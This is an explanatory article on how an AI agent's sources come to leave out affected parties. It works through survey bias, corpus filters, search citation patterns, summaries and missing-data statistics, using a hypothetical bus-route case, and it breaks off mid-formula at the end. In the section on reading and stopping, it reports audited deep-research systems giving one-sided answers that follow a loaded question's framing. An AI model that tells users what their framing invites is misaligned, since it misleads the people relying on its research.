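# Detecting That an AI Agent's Information Sources Systematically Omit Affected Parties

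## What it means for sources to omit an affected party

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks for someone. It searches, reads, recommends, and sometimes acts directly by sending a message or changing a record. The information it uses to make a decision comes from its sources, which can include documents, datasets, surveys, search indexes and users' messages. An affected party is a person, group or other being whose interests the action changes, whether or not they take part in the decision. Sources can contain a great deal of information about a decision but almost nothing from some of the people it will affect. An agent that relies on them may then give advice that fits its evidence closely but misjudges what the action will do and whom it will affect.

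This already matters in public consultation. US federal agencies invite anyone to comment on proposed rules before finalising them. At least seven agencies report using AI tools to help analyse the comments, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a dataset of 42.3 million comments. Even a tool that sorts the comments well has none from people who didn't write in.

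### How an agent comes by its information

The most direct source is the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers: the user's request, the operator's instructions and any files the user attaches. Another common set-up is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component, the retriever, ranks documents by how well they match a query and passes the top few to the model, which answers from them. *QUEST* (2026), a project to train research agents, describes such agents as splitting a complex task into intermediate goals, running web queries, reading the pages and writing up what they find with citations. On long searches, QUEST's own agents carry forward compact summaries of what they have gathered.

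*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces an agent's research process to three actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. A search returns a fixed number of top results, each with a title, address and snippet, and a fetch returns the text of a page. The agent searches and fetches until it has a pool of evidence, then writes its report from the question and the pool. The paper judges the report on whether the pool supports it, whether it reconciles the sources consistently, and whether it completes the task. Support and consistency depend only on the pool, so if no document in the pool mentions tenants, omitting them doesn't lower a rent report's score on either measure. A judge of completeness could mark the report down for the omission, but only if the judge already had tenants in mind.

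Nothing in this loop prompts the agent to check who is missing. Current agents lack what *Agents of Chaos* (2026) calls a stakeholder model, an explicit representation of whom they serve, whom they deal with and whom their actions might affect.

A model's general knowledge is also not a safe substitute for input from the omitted parties. Spangher and colleagues gave language models proposed federal rules and asked how the rules should change. Only 18 to 30% of the generated feedback matched comments that people had made. Feedback from most of the models favored government commenters, overlapping with up to 68% of their claims, and agreed least with labor unions, overlapping with as little as 26% of theirs. The feedback also lacked the arguments from lived experience that people made. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew.

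### A bus route

In a hypothetical case, a city is considering cutting a bus route that 10,000 people ride each week. Of these riders, 7,000 have a travel account and 3,000 pay cash without one. The city asks an AI agent for advice, and the agent relies on an online survey with 1,000 responses, 50 of them from cash riders. The respondents in each group are typical of that group.

| | Riders | Answers | Support for the cut |
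|---|---|---|---|
| Account riders | 7,000 | 950 | 60% |
| Cash riders | 3,000 | 50 | 20% |

The survey result weights each group by its answers:

(950 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.20) / 1,000 = (570 + 10) / 1,000 = 58%

The true figure weights each group by its riders:

(7,000 × 0.60 + 3,000 × 0.20) / 10,000 = (4,200 + 600) / 10,000 = 48%

The ten-point difference comes entirely from the mix of riders who answered. Cash riders make up 30% of riders but 5% of answers, a shortfall of 25 points. Their support for the cut differs from that of other riders by 40 points, which produces an error of 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. The agent therefore tells the city that a clear majority of riders backs the cut, when slightly more than half do not.

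Every answer in the survey is truthful, and so is the sentence "58% of the riders who answered support the cut". A fact-checker who traced each figure to its origin would find no mistake, because the error arises only when someone reads "riders who answered" as "riders". *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes this as a limit of such methods, since a claim can be logically sound and still mislead when readers infer more than the premises support. According to *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of misleading news previews, most existing work on automated checking fetches outside evidence to test whether content is correct, and few researchers have studied content that is correct but misleads by omission.

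### Inclusion probability and systematic omission

A party's inclusion probability is the chance that the party, or a document from it, reaches the agent. In the bus survey, this probability is 13.6% (950 in 7,000) for an account rider and 1.7% (50 in 3,000) for a cash rider, so a cash rider is about one-eighth as likely to be included.

Survey statisticians break this chance into stages. *The Undercoverage–Nonresponse Tradeoff*, by Eckman and Kreuter, separates coverage from response. Coverage requires every member of the population to have a known and positive chance of selection, and response requires those selected to take part. A cash rider may never see the link to the survey, or may see it and ignore it. The number of answers is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ.

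A group is unreachable if its inclusion probability is zero under the present sources. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) gives the example of a web survey that, in practice, only households with broadband can answer; reminders will not bring in the others. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (2018) points out that how badly this distorts a result depends on how large the uncovered part of the population is and how much it differs from the rest.

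Nobody can calculate an inclusion probability from the survey answers alone. The denominators of the 13.6% and the 1.7% are rider counts from a frame, which is an independent list or count of the population used to check the sources, such as a census or a register. With only the survey, the agent would see fifty cash riders and have no grounds for calling that few.

Sampling frames also leave people out. The University of Michigan's glossary entry *Coverage error* applies the term to any failure of the frame to match the population one to one, and lists missing members among the causes. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) reports that Uruguay's 2023 census missed an estimated 10.3% of the population. In Montevideo, the census missed about 18% of people in the lowest socioeconomic stratum and roughly 3% in the highest. Government records helped correct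 the headcount, but poor and informally employed people are also more likely to be missing from those records.

Omission is systematic when it follows from how people produce or select the sources, so that more material of the same kind does not repair it. Had every rider had the same 10% chance of answering, the survey would have contained about 300 cash riders, give or take thirty, and a larger survey would have come closer still to their true share. Ferreira and Goyeneche write the error that uneven omission causes in an average as a product:

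error = share of the population missing × (average among those counted − average among those missing)

In the bus case, 9,000 of the 10,000 riders did not answer the survey, and 46.9% of those 9,000 support the cut. The survey therefore overstates support by 0.9 × (58 − 46.9), or 10 points, but neither the 9,000 nor the 46.9% appears in it. If the missing riders supported the cut at the same rate as those who answered, the error would be zero. They might still have needs that nobody had heard about, which an average would not reveal.

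Suppose the city keeps the survey open until 5,000 riders have answered, in the same proportions. That makes 4,750 account riders and 250 cash riders, and the result is still 58%. The usual 95% margin of error shrinks from about 3 points to about 1.4, but it is still centered on the wrong number. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng named this the Big Data Paradox, which is restated as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves" in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election.

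This has happened in large surveys. Bradley and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of COVID-19 vaccination and found that the two largest had much smaller margins of error but much more bias than a small poll by Axios and Ipsos. They could detect the bias because the CDC, the US public health agency, had its own vaccination figures to compare against. They warn that the surveys' other questions might have no such benchmark, in which case finding no evidence of bias proves little. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply by the designers of one of the large surveys, agreed that a large sample doesn't guarantee accuracy, but denied that any one number can sum up whether a survey suits every purpose, such as tracking trends. That seems fair, within limits. A yearly bus survey with the same skew could show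 whether support was rising, provided the skew held steady and support changed in the same way in both groups, but it would still give the city the wrong level of support.

### Absent, spoken about, outnumbered

An affected party may be absent altogether, with no source that comes from it or mentions it. Ferreira and Goyeneche distinguish residents whose dwelling the census-takers found but whom they could not contact from people whom the census neither identified nor counted. Only an outside source or a follow-up check reveals the second group. The shopkeepers along the bus route are absent in this way, because the survey covered only riders and the table of answers contains no sign that there are shops.

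Sources can also discuss a party without including its own voice. *Refugee Journalism Project new report shows 64% of news broadcasts about refugees* (Brent, 2021) describes an analysis of a year of weekday coverage on the BBC, ITV and Sky News. In 64% of the broadcasts about refugees, migrants and asylum seekers, the coverage did not include the voice of anyone from these groups. A check that only searched for mentions of the groups would miss this omission. What others say about a party does not replace its own account. A third of the broadcasts presented these groups as threats, and participants with a migration background who discussed the findings called the portrayal "if not misleading, at least incomplete".

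The cash riders' case is different because they do speak, but far less than their share. Someone who skimmed the survey would find fifty of them giving their view, and the shortfall shows only when that count is compared with a frame. The Global Media Monitoring Project's *GMMP 2025 Key Findings* (2025) reports a similar count for the world's news on 6 May 2025. Women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news, compared with about half of the population. The figure combines speaking with being spoken about, so it measures presence better than voice. Half of the population is also a rough yardstick for any one decision. For a bus route, the better comparison is with the group's share of riders, or of whoever else the cut would affect.

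### Effects that no source records

Sources can include every party and still leave out what happens to them. The bus survey covers whether riders support the cut, but not the clinic appointments that some of them will miss next winter. Nobody has documented those missed appointments because they have not happened yet. Riders are also unlikely to know that a neighbouring district must pay for extra school transport once the route closes, a cost that appears only in that district's accounts.

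Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* uses a case from a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the earth. Some regions get a milder climate, while others get fiercer storms. An agent with complete information about Texas, but only Texas, would know nothing about most of the people who benefit or are harmed.

When sources leave out an effect, they can also hide the people it falls on. Until someone considers school transport, the neighbouring district's taxpayers do not appear to be affected, and collecting ten thousand more answers from riders would not reveal that they are.

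### Who counts as affected

Official definitions of affected parties are broad. EFRAG's *Glossary* for the European Union's sustainability reporting standards defines affected stakeholders as individuals or groups whose interests are or could be affected, positively or negatively, by a company's activities and business relationships. The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI also includes those whom AI systems affect "indirectly". In MIT's *Affected Stakeholder*, an entry in its catalogue of AI risks, the term covers only those affected indirectly.

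The list of affected parties becomes hard to limit once it includes those affected indirectly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that helps physicians write clinical notes. The physician is the user, but the model also affects patients, and then families, insurers and hospital administrators. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues concede in the paper that listing everyone can seem intractable and that there is no formula for deciding whom to put first, but they suggest looking for those most likely to be harmed, now or in the longer term. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) similarly ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when an AI system faces the public.

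Democratic theorists have debated a related problem for decades. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray show that the principle's reach depends on the meaning of "affects", which may cover any interest that a decision might touch, or only fundamental ones. Robert Dahl, who gave the principle its best-known modern form, recalled a friend's half-serious remark that Latin Americans should vote in US elections because of how those elections affect them. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, compares the principle with two rivals, one giving a say to those subject to a decision and the other to those who share national, social or cultural ties. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither the all-affected principle nor the rival based on being subject to a decision satisfactory. Arrhenius, in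 *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, observes that future generations raise a further difficulty because they cannot take part and would need proxies.

These disputes are about who should have a say, which an agent doesn't need to settle before it gives advice. Someone can oppose giving the neighbouring district a vote on the bus route and still think poorly of advice that ignores the burdens on that district. Fung and Gray describe a similar, modest use of the principle as a tripwire that gives a reason to investigate when a decision harms people who have no influence over it.

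Before an agent can check whether its sources omit an affected party, the agent or whoever instructs it has to decide whose interests count, because that decision defines the population to compare the sources with. A sampling frame can show that riders who pay cash answered a survey at an eighth of the rate of riders with accounts. But no count can show whether the city ought to weigh a shopkeeper's lost trade, or the interests of people who might move to the area in ten years.

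## Where affected parties drop out on the way to the agent

Suppose the city has decided that cash riders' interests count. It closed a similar route two years ago, and it asks the agent to find out how that closure affected people. The closure caused one cash rider to miss a clinic appointment. For the agent to learn of this, someone has to record the missed appointment, and someone has to publish the record in digital form. A filter or search index has to admit the document, a retriever has to rank it near the top, and the agent has to open it before it stops reading. The agent then has to keep the missed appointment in its summary.

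Each stage has a rule that determines what information gets through. Few of these rules mention any group of people, but some groups meet the rules' conditions less often than others. A rule may depend, for example, on whether a clinic asks patients why they missed an appointment or whether a web page contains a certain word.

### Recording and publication

An effect gets recorded when somebody has both a reason and the means to record it. A travel account logs every journey its holder makes, while a cash fare only adds to the day's takings. After the closure, the bus company could count the account holders who stopped travelling, but for cash riders it would see only a drop in takings.

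*Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (Tucker, 2025) uses the term algorithmic exclusion for cases where a system has too little data on someone to return any output about them. Those at risk include new immigrants, survivors of domestic violence who use alias names, and people without internet access. Tucker traces the gaps to the same forces that marginalize people offline, such as less contact with the institutions that collect data. The article gives no rates, but Ferreira and Goyeneche's figures show that the Uruguayan census missed poor residents of Montevideo far more often than rich ones.

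A research agent can hide this kind of exclusion because it can write a fluent page about riders even when it has no data on those who pay cash. A credit-scoring system with no data on an applicant may at least return no score, which someone might notice.

Many records also stay in a filing cabinet or an internal complaints log. Publishing takes time, money and an outlet, so organizations with staff publish more than people without them. In academic research, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) counted who publishes on bias in AI. Of the 692 papers examined in *Whose fairness?*, 48.7% had a first author in the United States. In general fairness research, which supplies definitions and benchmarks to the other areas, the figure was 58.3%. Low- and middle-income countries were largely absent. The papers came mainly from large databases such as Scopus and IEEE Xplore, so some of the imbalance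 may reflect what those databases index. The count also doesn't measure how much relevant work went unpublished.

### Filters and indexes

Developers of language models collect text from the web and filter it before training. C4, the corpus of English web text used to train the T5 language model, is a well-documented early example. Its makers dropped every page that contained any word on a blocklist originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocompletions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist, using a classifier that estimates a page's variety of English from its wording.

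| Variety of English | Pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

The list was meant to catch obscene and hateful text, but only 31% of the excluded pages belonged to largely sexual clusters. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed, and some of the excluded pages discussed same-sex marriage.

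Many developers now use trained classifiers instead of word lists or alongside them, but the skew remains. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language (their term for the variety) than White Mainstream English. They also measured the share of documents in African American Language in 12 training corpora, and the lowest was 0.007%.

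The counts suggest that the blocklist only partly explains why C4 contains so little African American Language. The variety made up about 0.11% of documents before the blocklist was applied and about 0.07% after, so the corpus would contain very little of it even without the blocklist. Most of the scarcity arose earlier, through what people had put on the web, what the crawler had fetched, or what C4's other filters had removed.

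These percentages are rough because both teams relied on the same classifier. When three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts it had picked out, they found features of the variety in only 44.7% of those it rated 50 to 60% likely, and in 23% of those it rated at least 90% likely. It had misclassified lists of search terms and rappers' names. Of the texts in the filtered corpus that did have these features, the annotators thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts. So a corpus can contain a community's way of speaking but little text from its members.

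Different filters also remove different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. Word lists and toxicity classifiers mostly removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. The word list associated with C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Filters that keep text resembling a "high-quality" sample removed a larger share of mentions of men, and the most aggressive of these removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. The method counts only people who appear in Wikipedia and its companion database Wikidata, so the audit would also miss most bus riders.

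Quality filters can also favor wealthier institutions. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that researchers found the filter for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was more likely to rate text as high quality if it came from wealthier, urban and larger schools. *AboutMe* (2024) examines ten quality and English-language filters using website creators' self-descriptions.

A training filter changes what a model learns from, which may affect which groups the agent later searches for. The agent can still find the filtered pages through search. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now tend not to release their filtering code or its results, so outsiders can rarely repeat the comparison that Dodge and colleagues made.

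### Search results

A retriever ranks documents by how well they match the query and by whatever else its designers chose to reward. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, put 120 questions to ten AI-search platforms in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The 20 most-cited sites received from 20.5% to 70.8% of each platform's citations, with the lowest share on DeepSeek and the highest on Wenxin, which belongs to the Chinese search company Baidu.

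The favored sites differ between platforms. On average, two platforms' top-20 lists had about six or seven sites in common (an overlap of 0.201, the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on either). Some platforms also cite their owners' sites more often. Baidu's own sites received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share on the other platforms. A tenants' group that posts on one site may therefore be easy for one agent to find and almost impossible for another.

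Researchers disagree about whether AI search concentrates attention more than ordinary search does. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, collected 2.8 million results from 24,000 queries across 243 countries. Google's AI answers linked to the thousand most-visited websites more often than its ordinary results did, and to less-visited sites less often. But *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines draw on a less concentrated set of sites than traditional ones, and that all but ChatGPT return less popular sites overall. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) also found that most generative engines cite less popular sources than ordinary search. The studies may disagree partly because Aral and colleagues studied only Google, while the other two compared engines from several companies.

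Whether an agent's sources include affected parties may depend less on how popular the sites are than on who writes on them. Reddit is a single, very popular site with accounts from many people who would never build a website, while twenty obscure blogs about housing could all belong to landlords.

The type of site is more informative. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems and sorted the sites they returned by type. Social media and forums supplied 13.4% of Google's ordinary results and 8.5% of the citations in AI Overviews, the AI-written answers shown with those results. They supplied only 0.1% of the citations from GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, when it searched the web. That model took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and reference works, compared with about 10% for each Google system. If cash riders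 had complained about the closure on a local forum, an agent built like the OpenAI system would probably not have cited their posts.

All of these studies count citations in finished answers, so their counts reflect both the retriever's ranking and the model's choice among the results. An auditor has to test the retriever directly to separate the two.

### Reading and stopping

An agent opens some of its search results and stops when it judges that it has enough or when its budget runs out. It misses anyone whose account is further down the list, and how much that matters depends on what the unread pages contain. The user's wording also matters, because the agent derives its search queries from it.

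*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) audited deep research systems, which search in many steps and write long reports with citations. It used 168 questions on contested topics. Many leaned one way, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

| System | One-sided answers | Average number of sources listed |
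|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 18.3 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 57.2 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 7.7 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 33.2 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 3.6 |

More sources did not reliably bring in the other side. Gemini listed over four times as many as Perplexity and was one-sided more often.

The audit covered only questions and finished answers, so it can't show for certain where the other side dropped out, but one example gives a clue. When the researchers gave GPT-5's deep research system opposite versions of the same debate question, it answered each version one-sidedly, in agreement with the question's wording. The system could evidently argue either side, whether from search results or from its training. In this example, the other side therefore dropped out late, in the queries the system chose, the pages it opened or the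 text it wrote.

The test is also lenient, since a single opposing sentence is enough to pass. It checks for opposing sides rather than affected parties, so a report on rent control could pass with arguments for and against that all come from landlords and economists. The percentages are for 2025 systems answering questions that were often loaded, and they might be lower for newer systems or neutral questions.

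### Summaries

A summary has limited room, which favors points that are easy to extract and that many sources repeat. Huang and colleagues measured this by splitting each AI answer into single facts and checking which cited sources supported each one. In Google's AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average for sources cited in the same answer, while Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above it. An overview can therefore cite a forum thread while using little of what people wrote there.

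Sources with a negative tone scored 13.8 points below the average in the same system. That could matter a good deal here, because people harmed by a decision are likely to write about it negatively. The OpenAI system showed no significant effect of this kind.

Part of the 22.1-point forum gap may come from how Huang and colleagues scored sources. They used each source's best-matching passage, which gives long documents more chances to match, and forum posts are often short. When they instead averaged over all passages in a subsample, the shortfall for short sources in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. The paper doesn't report a corrected figure for forums.

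A more direct test has models summarize many opinions and checks whose views the summaries include. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the US on tariff policy and another 1,000 on how AI changes life. They asked each person whether their view differed from most Americans'. Language models then summarized all 1,000 opinions on a question, and a separate model trained on human ratings scored how well the summary captured each opinion, from 0 to 1.

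Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought they were in the minority. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also identified minority opinions by looking for text unlike the rest. The average gaps for this second group were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, while randomly chosen groups in the same proportions differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The two minority groups overlapped by less than 10%, and most models' summaries scored lower for both.

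These gaps are consistent but modest, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's own, at about 0.48. People with unusual opinions also don't necessarily belong to an affected group. One self-described minority view was that it was too early to tell what the tariffs would do. Still, a group that is rare in the input and writes hesitantly is at a disadvantage for both reasons, and extra input may not help. In a related test with up to 300 opinions, summary quality stopped improving after about 100.

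### How moderate losses multiply

Suppose the route that closed two years ago had 7,000 account riders and 3,000 cash riders, and that the closure caused each rider one hardship worth reporting. Suppose also that reports of these hardships can drop out at only four stages, which have the pass rates below.

| Stage | Cash riders | Account riders | Advantage to account riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone records the hardship | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 to 1 |
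| Someone publishes the record online | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.25 to 1 |
| The retriever ranks it near the top | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| The summary keeps it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 to 1 |

The chance of passing all four stages is the product of the rates:

cash riders: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%

account riders: 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.403, or about 40%

None of the four stages favors account riders by more than 2.25 to 1, but their combined effect is about 8 to 1. The agent's summary reflects 150 hardships of cash riders and about 2,820 of account riders, so cash riders make up 5% of what the agent reports, although they were 30% of the people harmed. An auditor who checked each stage separately and tolerated anything up to 2.5 to 1 would approve all four.

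Repairing only the worst stage still leaves a large gap. If a charity published cash riders' records as reliably as account riders', the cash riders' rate at that stage would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 and their overall rate from 5% to about 11%. Account riders would still be 3.6 times as likely to reach the agent. Because the stage rates multiply, a group with a zero rate at any stage never reaches the agent, however well the other stages work.

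Multiplying the rates is valid only if each rate is calculated from the accounts that reached that stage. It also hides differences within a group. A cash rider's account may have survived because a social worker wrote it down and an advocacy group put it online. The 150 hardships that reach the agent could then differ in kind from the 2,850 that do not, and the agent would be wrong to treat them as a small but representative sample.

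### Finding the stage at fault

To detect that a party was lost at a particular stage, an auditor has to compare that stage's input with its output. This is easiest for summaries, because the agent's log can contain both the pages it opened and the text it wrote. The auditor can list the parties that appear in the pages and check the summary for each one. The log can also record which search results the agent didn't open.

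The auditor needs more access to make the comparison at the earlier stages. To detect a loss in ranking, the auditor must know of a relevant document in the index that the retriever failed to return. A loss in filtering can be detected only with an unfiltered copy, which Dodge and colleagues had. To find what was never published, the auditor needs access to the bus company's complaints log or the clinic's paper files. If nobody recorded the hardship, there is no earlier document to compare with, so the auditor needs an outside count of the people who used the route or has to ask some of them.

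Which detection method can work therefore depends on the stage where the omission happened. Running more searches might turn up a complaint that the retriever ranked fortieth, but not one that nobody wrote down. Comparing several sources can reveal gaps if the sources have different origins, but ten websites found through the same search index share that index's gaps.

Suppose the agent searches for cash riders' complaints about the old closure and finds none. It can't tell from the empty result alone whether the closure harmed no cash riders or harmed hundreds whose complaints dropped out at one stage or another.

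## What can be inferred from the sources alone

An agent that finds no complaints from cash riders can try to work out why from the material it does have. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name of missing data. They have proved that an agent can sometimes show from its sources alone that a gap is distorting the picture, but never that a gap is harmless.

### Three kinds of gap

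Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to be missing and still draw correct conclusions. The three categories of missing data that statisticians now use go back to that paper. For the bus survey, let Y be a rider's view of the cut and X the rider's payment method, and let R equal 1 if the rider answers and 0 if not. Assume for now that the city knows X for all 10,000 riders, so only Y has missing values.

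Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every rider has the same chance of answering:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

If the city chose 1,000 riders at random and all of them answered, the simple average of their answers would be close to the true 48%.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of answering can differ between payment methods but, among riders who pay the same way, does not depend on their view:

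P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" (MAR) is misleading because the answers can be far from a random selection. Account riders were eight times as likely to answer the bus survey as cash riders. The data are still MAR because the riders who answered were typical of their payment group. The city can therefore weight each group by its true size, which corrects the survey's 58% to 48%.

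Knowing more about each rider often makes MAR easier to believe, but adding a variable to the analysis can also break MAR where it would otherwise have held, as Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*. They studied changes in sexual identity among participants in a Stockholm health survey. Their results indicated that the analysis should leave out income, and including it pulled the estimated effects toward zero.

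Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of answering depends on the unseen value even after the analyst has allowed for everything observed:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(R = 1 | X)

Suppose that cash riders who oppose the cut are angry and therefore four times as likely to answer as those who support it. The 40 opponents and 10 supporters who answered could then come from groups of 1,500 each. Support among all riders would be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57%. Weighting would have moved the city's estimate from 58%, one point too high, to 48%, nine points too low.

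### Different worlds, identical data

The survey answers cannot settle which of these descriptions of the cash riders is true.

| | Cash riders who answered are typical (MAR) | Opponents are four times as likely to answer (MNAR) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash riders who support the cut | 600 | 1,500 |
| Share of those supporters who answer | 1.67% | 0.67% |
| Cash riders who oppose the cut | 2,400 | 1,500 |
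| Share of those opponents who answer | 1.67% | 2.67% |
| Answers for and against | 10 and 40 | 10 and 40 |
| Support among all riders | 48% | 57% |

The 48% figure depends on an identifying assumption, one that links what the analyst sees to what they don't and that the observed data cannot test. Here the assumption is that the cash riders who answered resemble those who did not. A hypothetical case can stipulate this, but an analyst studying a real city would have to argue for it.

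If no cash rider answers, the survey consists only of account riders, 60% of whom support the cut. If 20% of cash riders support it, overall support is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%. If 80% of them do, it is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 80% = 66%. An agent would receive the same answers in both cases, so no calculation on those answers could distinguish the two cases, even if all 7,000 account riders responded.

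If the city doesn't know who pays cash, the data are missing not at random (MNAR) in both of these worlds, because riders' views and their chance of answering both vary with a payment method that nobody recorded. If the city does know, the data technically satisfy the formula for missing at random (MAR), since cash riders stay silent whatever they think, but there are no cash riders' answers to weight. MAR is therefore useful only if riders of every kind have some chance of answering, a condition that Mathur and colleagues state as a separate assumption and that an unreachable group violates.

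### Every MNAR model has a MAR twin

The bus table is an instance of a general theorem. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved that for any missing-not-at-random model fitted to incomplete data, some missing-at-random model fits the observed data exactly as well (*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, 2008).

The proof starts by splitting a model of the complete data into three factors:

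P(which values are missing) × P(seen values | which are missing) × P(unseen values | seen values, which are missing)

The observed data bear only on the first two factors, and the third comes from the analyst's assumptions. An analyst can therefore turn any MNAR model into a MAR model that fits the observed data equally well. This requires keeping the first two factors and replacing the third with a version in which the unseen values depend on the seen ones but not on which values are missing. In the bus table, this means assigning the 2,950 cash riders who did not answer the same 20% support as the 50 who did.

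Mathur and colleagues add that at most one MAR description fits a given set of observed data, as long as complete records have some chance of occurring whatever the values are. Methods that assume only MAR all converge on that description, whether or not MAR is true. An agent might weight the bus survey, then fill in the missing answers by simulation, then fit a likelihood model, and get 48% each time. The results would agree because all three methods assume MAR, so their agreement would not be evidence for that assumption.

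Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a survey of about 2,000 Slovenians in late 1990, a month before the country voted on independence from Yugoslavia. Many respondents answered "don't know" to some questions. One analysis that assumed these answers were missing at random (MAR) estimated that 89.2% of people would turn out and vote yes. Another that assumed they were missing not at random (MNAR) estimated 78.2%. Several MNAR models fitted the survey perfectly but gave different estimates for the people who had said "don't know". All of these models had the same MAR counterpart, which gave 89.2%. The actual figure in the vote was 88.5%.

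Molenberghs and colleagues take this as evidence that MAR is a sensible main assumption. But it is only one case, and interviewers had reached the people who said "don't know", most of whom answered some of the questions. Cash riders who never saw a survey gave no answers at all. No one could have known that 89.2% was the better estimate until the vote supplied a figure from outside the survey.

Others trust the assumption that data are missing at random (MAR) much less. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) argues that MAR is rarely credible for data collected by passively observing a population, which would include most of what a research agent finds on the web. The paper suggests that an ideal randomized experiment may be the only setting in which scientists agree that MAR is highly credible. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*,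 Dominitz and Manski (2025) argue that only a different type of data or added assumptions can close the gap left by missing data, though stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

Dominitz and Manski also see no sign that current machine learning systems will handle missing data better than people do. That forecast could prove wrong, since a capable agent may be very good at finding a second dataset or thinking of explanations that people missed. But if two worlds produce the same data, no agent can distinguish them using only those data, however intelligent it is.

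### Assumptions that recover the answer

*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2019) shows that an analyst can sometimes recover the truth from data that are missing not at random (MNAR), even when a value affects whether it is missing. The paper's example concerns income, but the method also works for a bus survey.

Suppose that in another city, 80% of the riders who answer a survey support a cut, and that whether riders answer depends only on their view. Among those who answered, 20% of supporters and 60% of opponents live in the east of the city. Where riders live has no separate effect on whether they answer, so the same percentages hold for all supporters and all opponents. The city knows from its records that 40% of all riders live in the east. If s is the share of all riders who support the cut, then:

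0.2s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.4, so s = 0.5

True support is 50%, although the survey found 80%. To work out the true figure, the city needed a figure for all riders and an assumption about why people answer the survey.

The same assumption, that only riders' views determined who answered, fails in the original bus survey. Cash riders made up 1.7% of the supporters who answered (10 of 580) and 9.5% of the opponents (40 of 420). If the assumption held, their share of the population would have to lie between those two percentages. It is 30% in the frame, so the city can reject the assumption. The city still can't choose between the two explanations in the table, because both match the frame.

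### What the observed data can refute

Some assumptions about missing data can be checked against the observed data. The easiest to check is that values are missing completely at random (MCAR). If they are, people who skipped a question should look like everyone else on the questions they did answer. The best-known check is a test that the statistician Roderick Little published in 1988. *Little's Test of Missing Completely at Random* (Li, 2018) describes the test and supplies software for it.

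The test sorts records into groups according to which values are missing. It then compares each group's averages with the averages estimated for everyone:

d² = Σ nⱼ (ȳⱼ − μⱼ)ᵀ Sⱼ⁻¹ (ȳⱼ − μⱼ)

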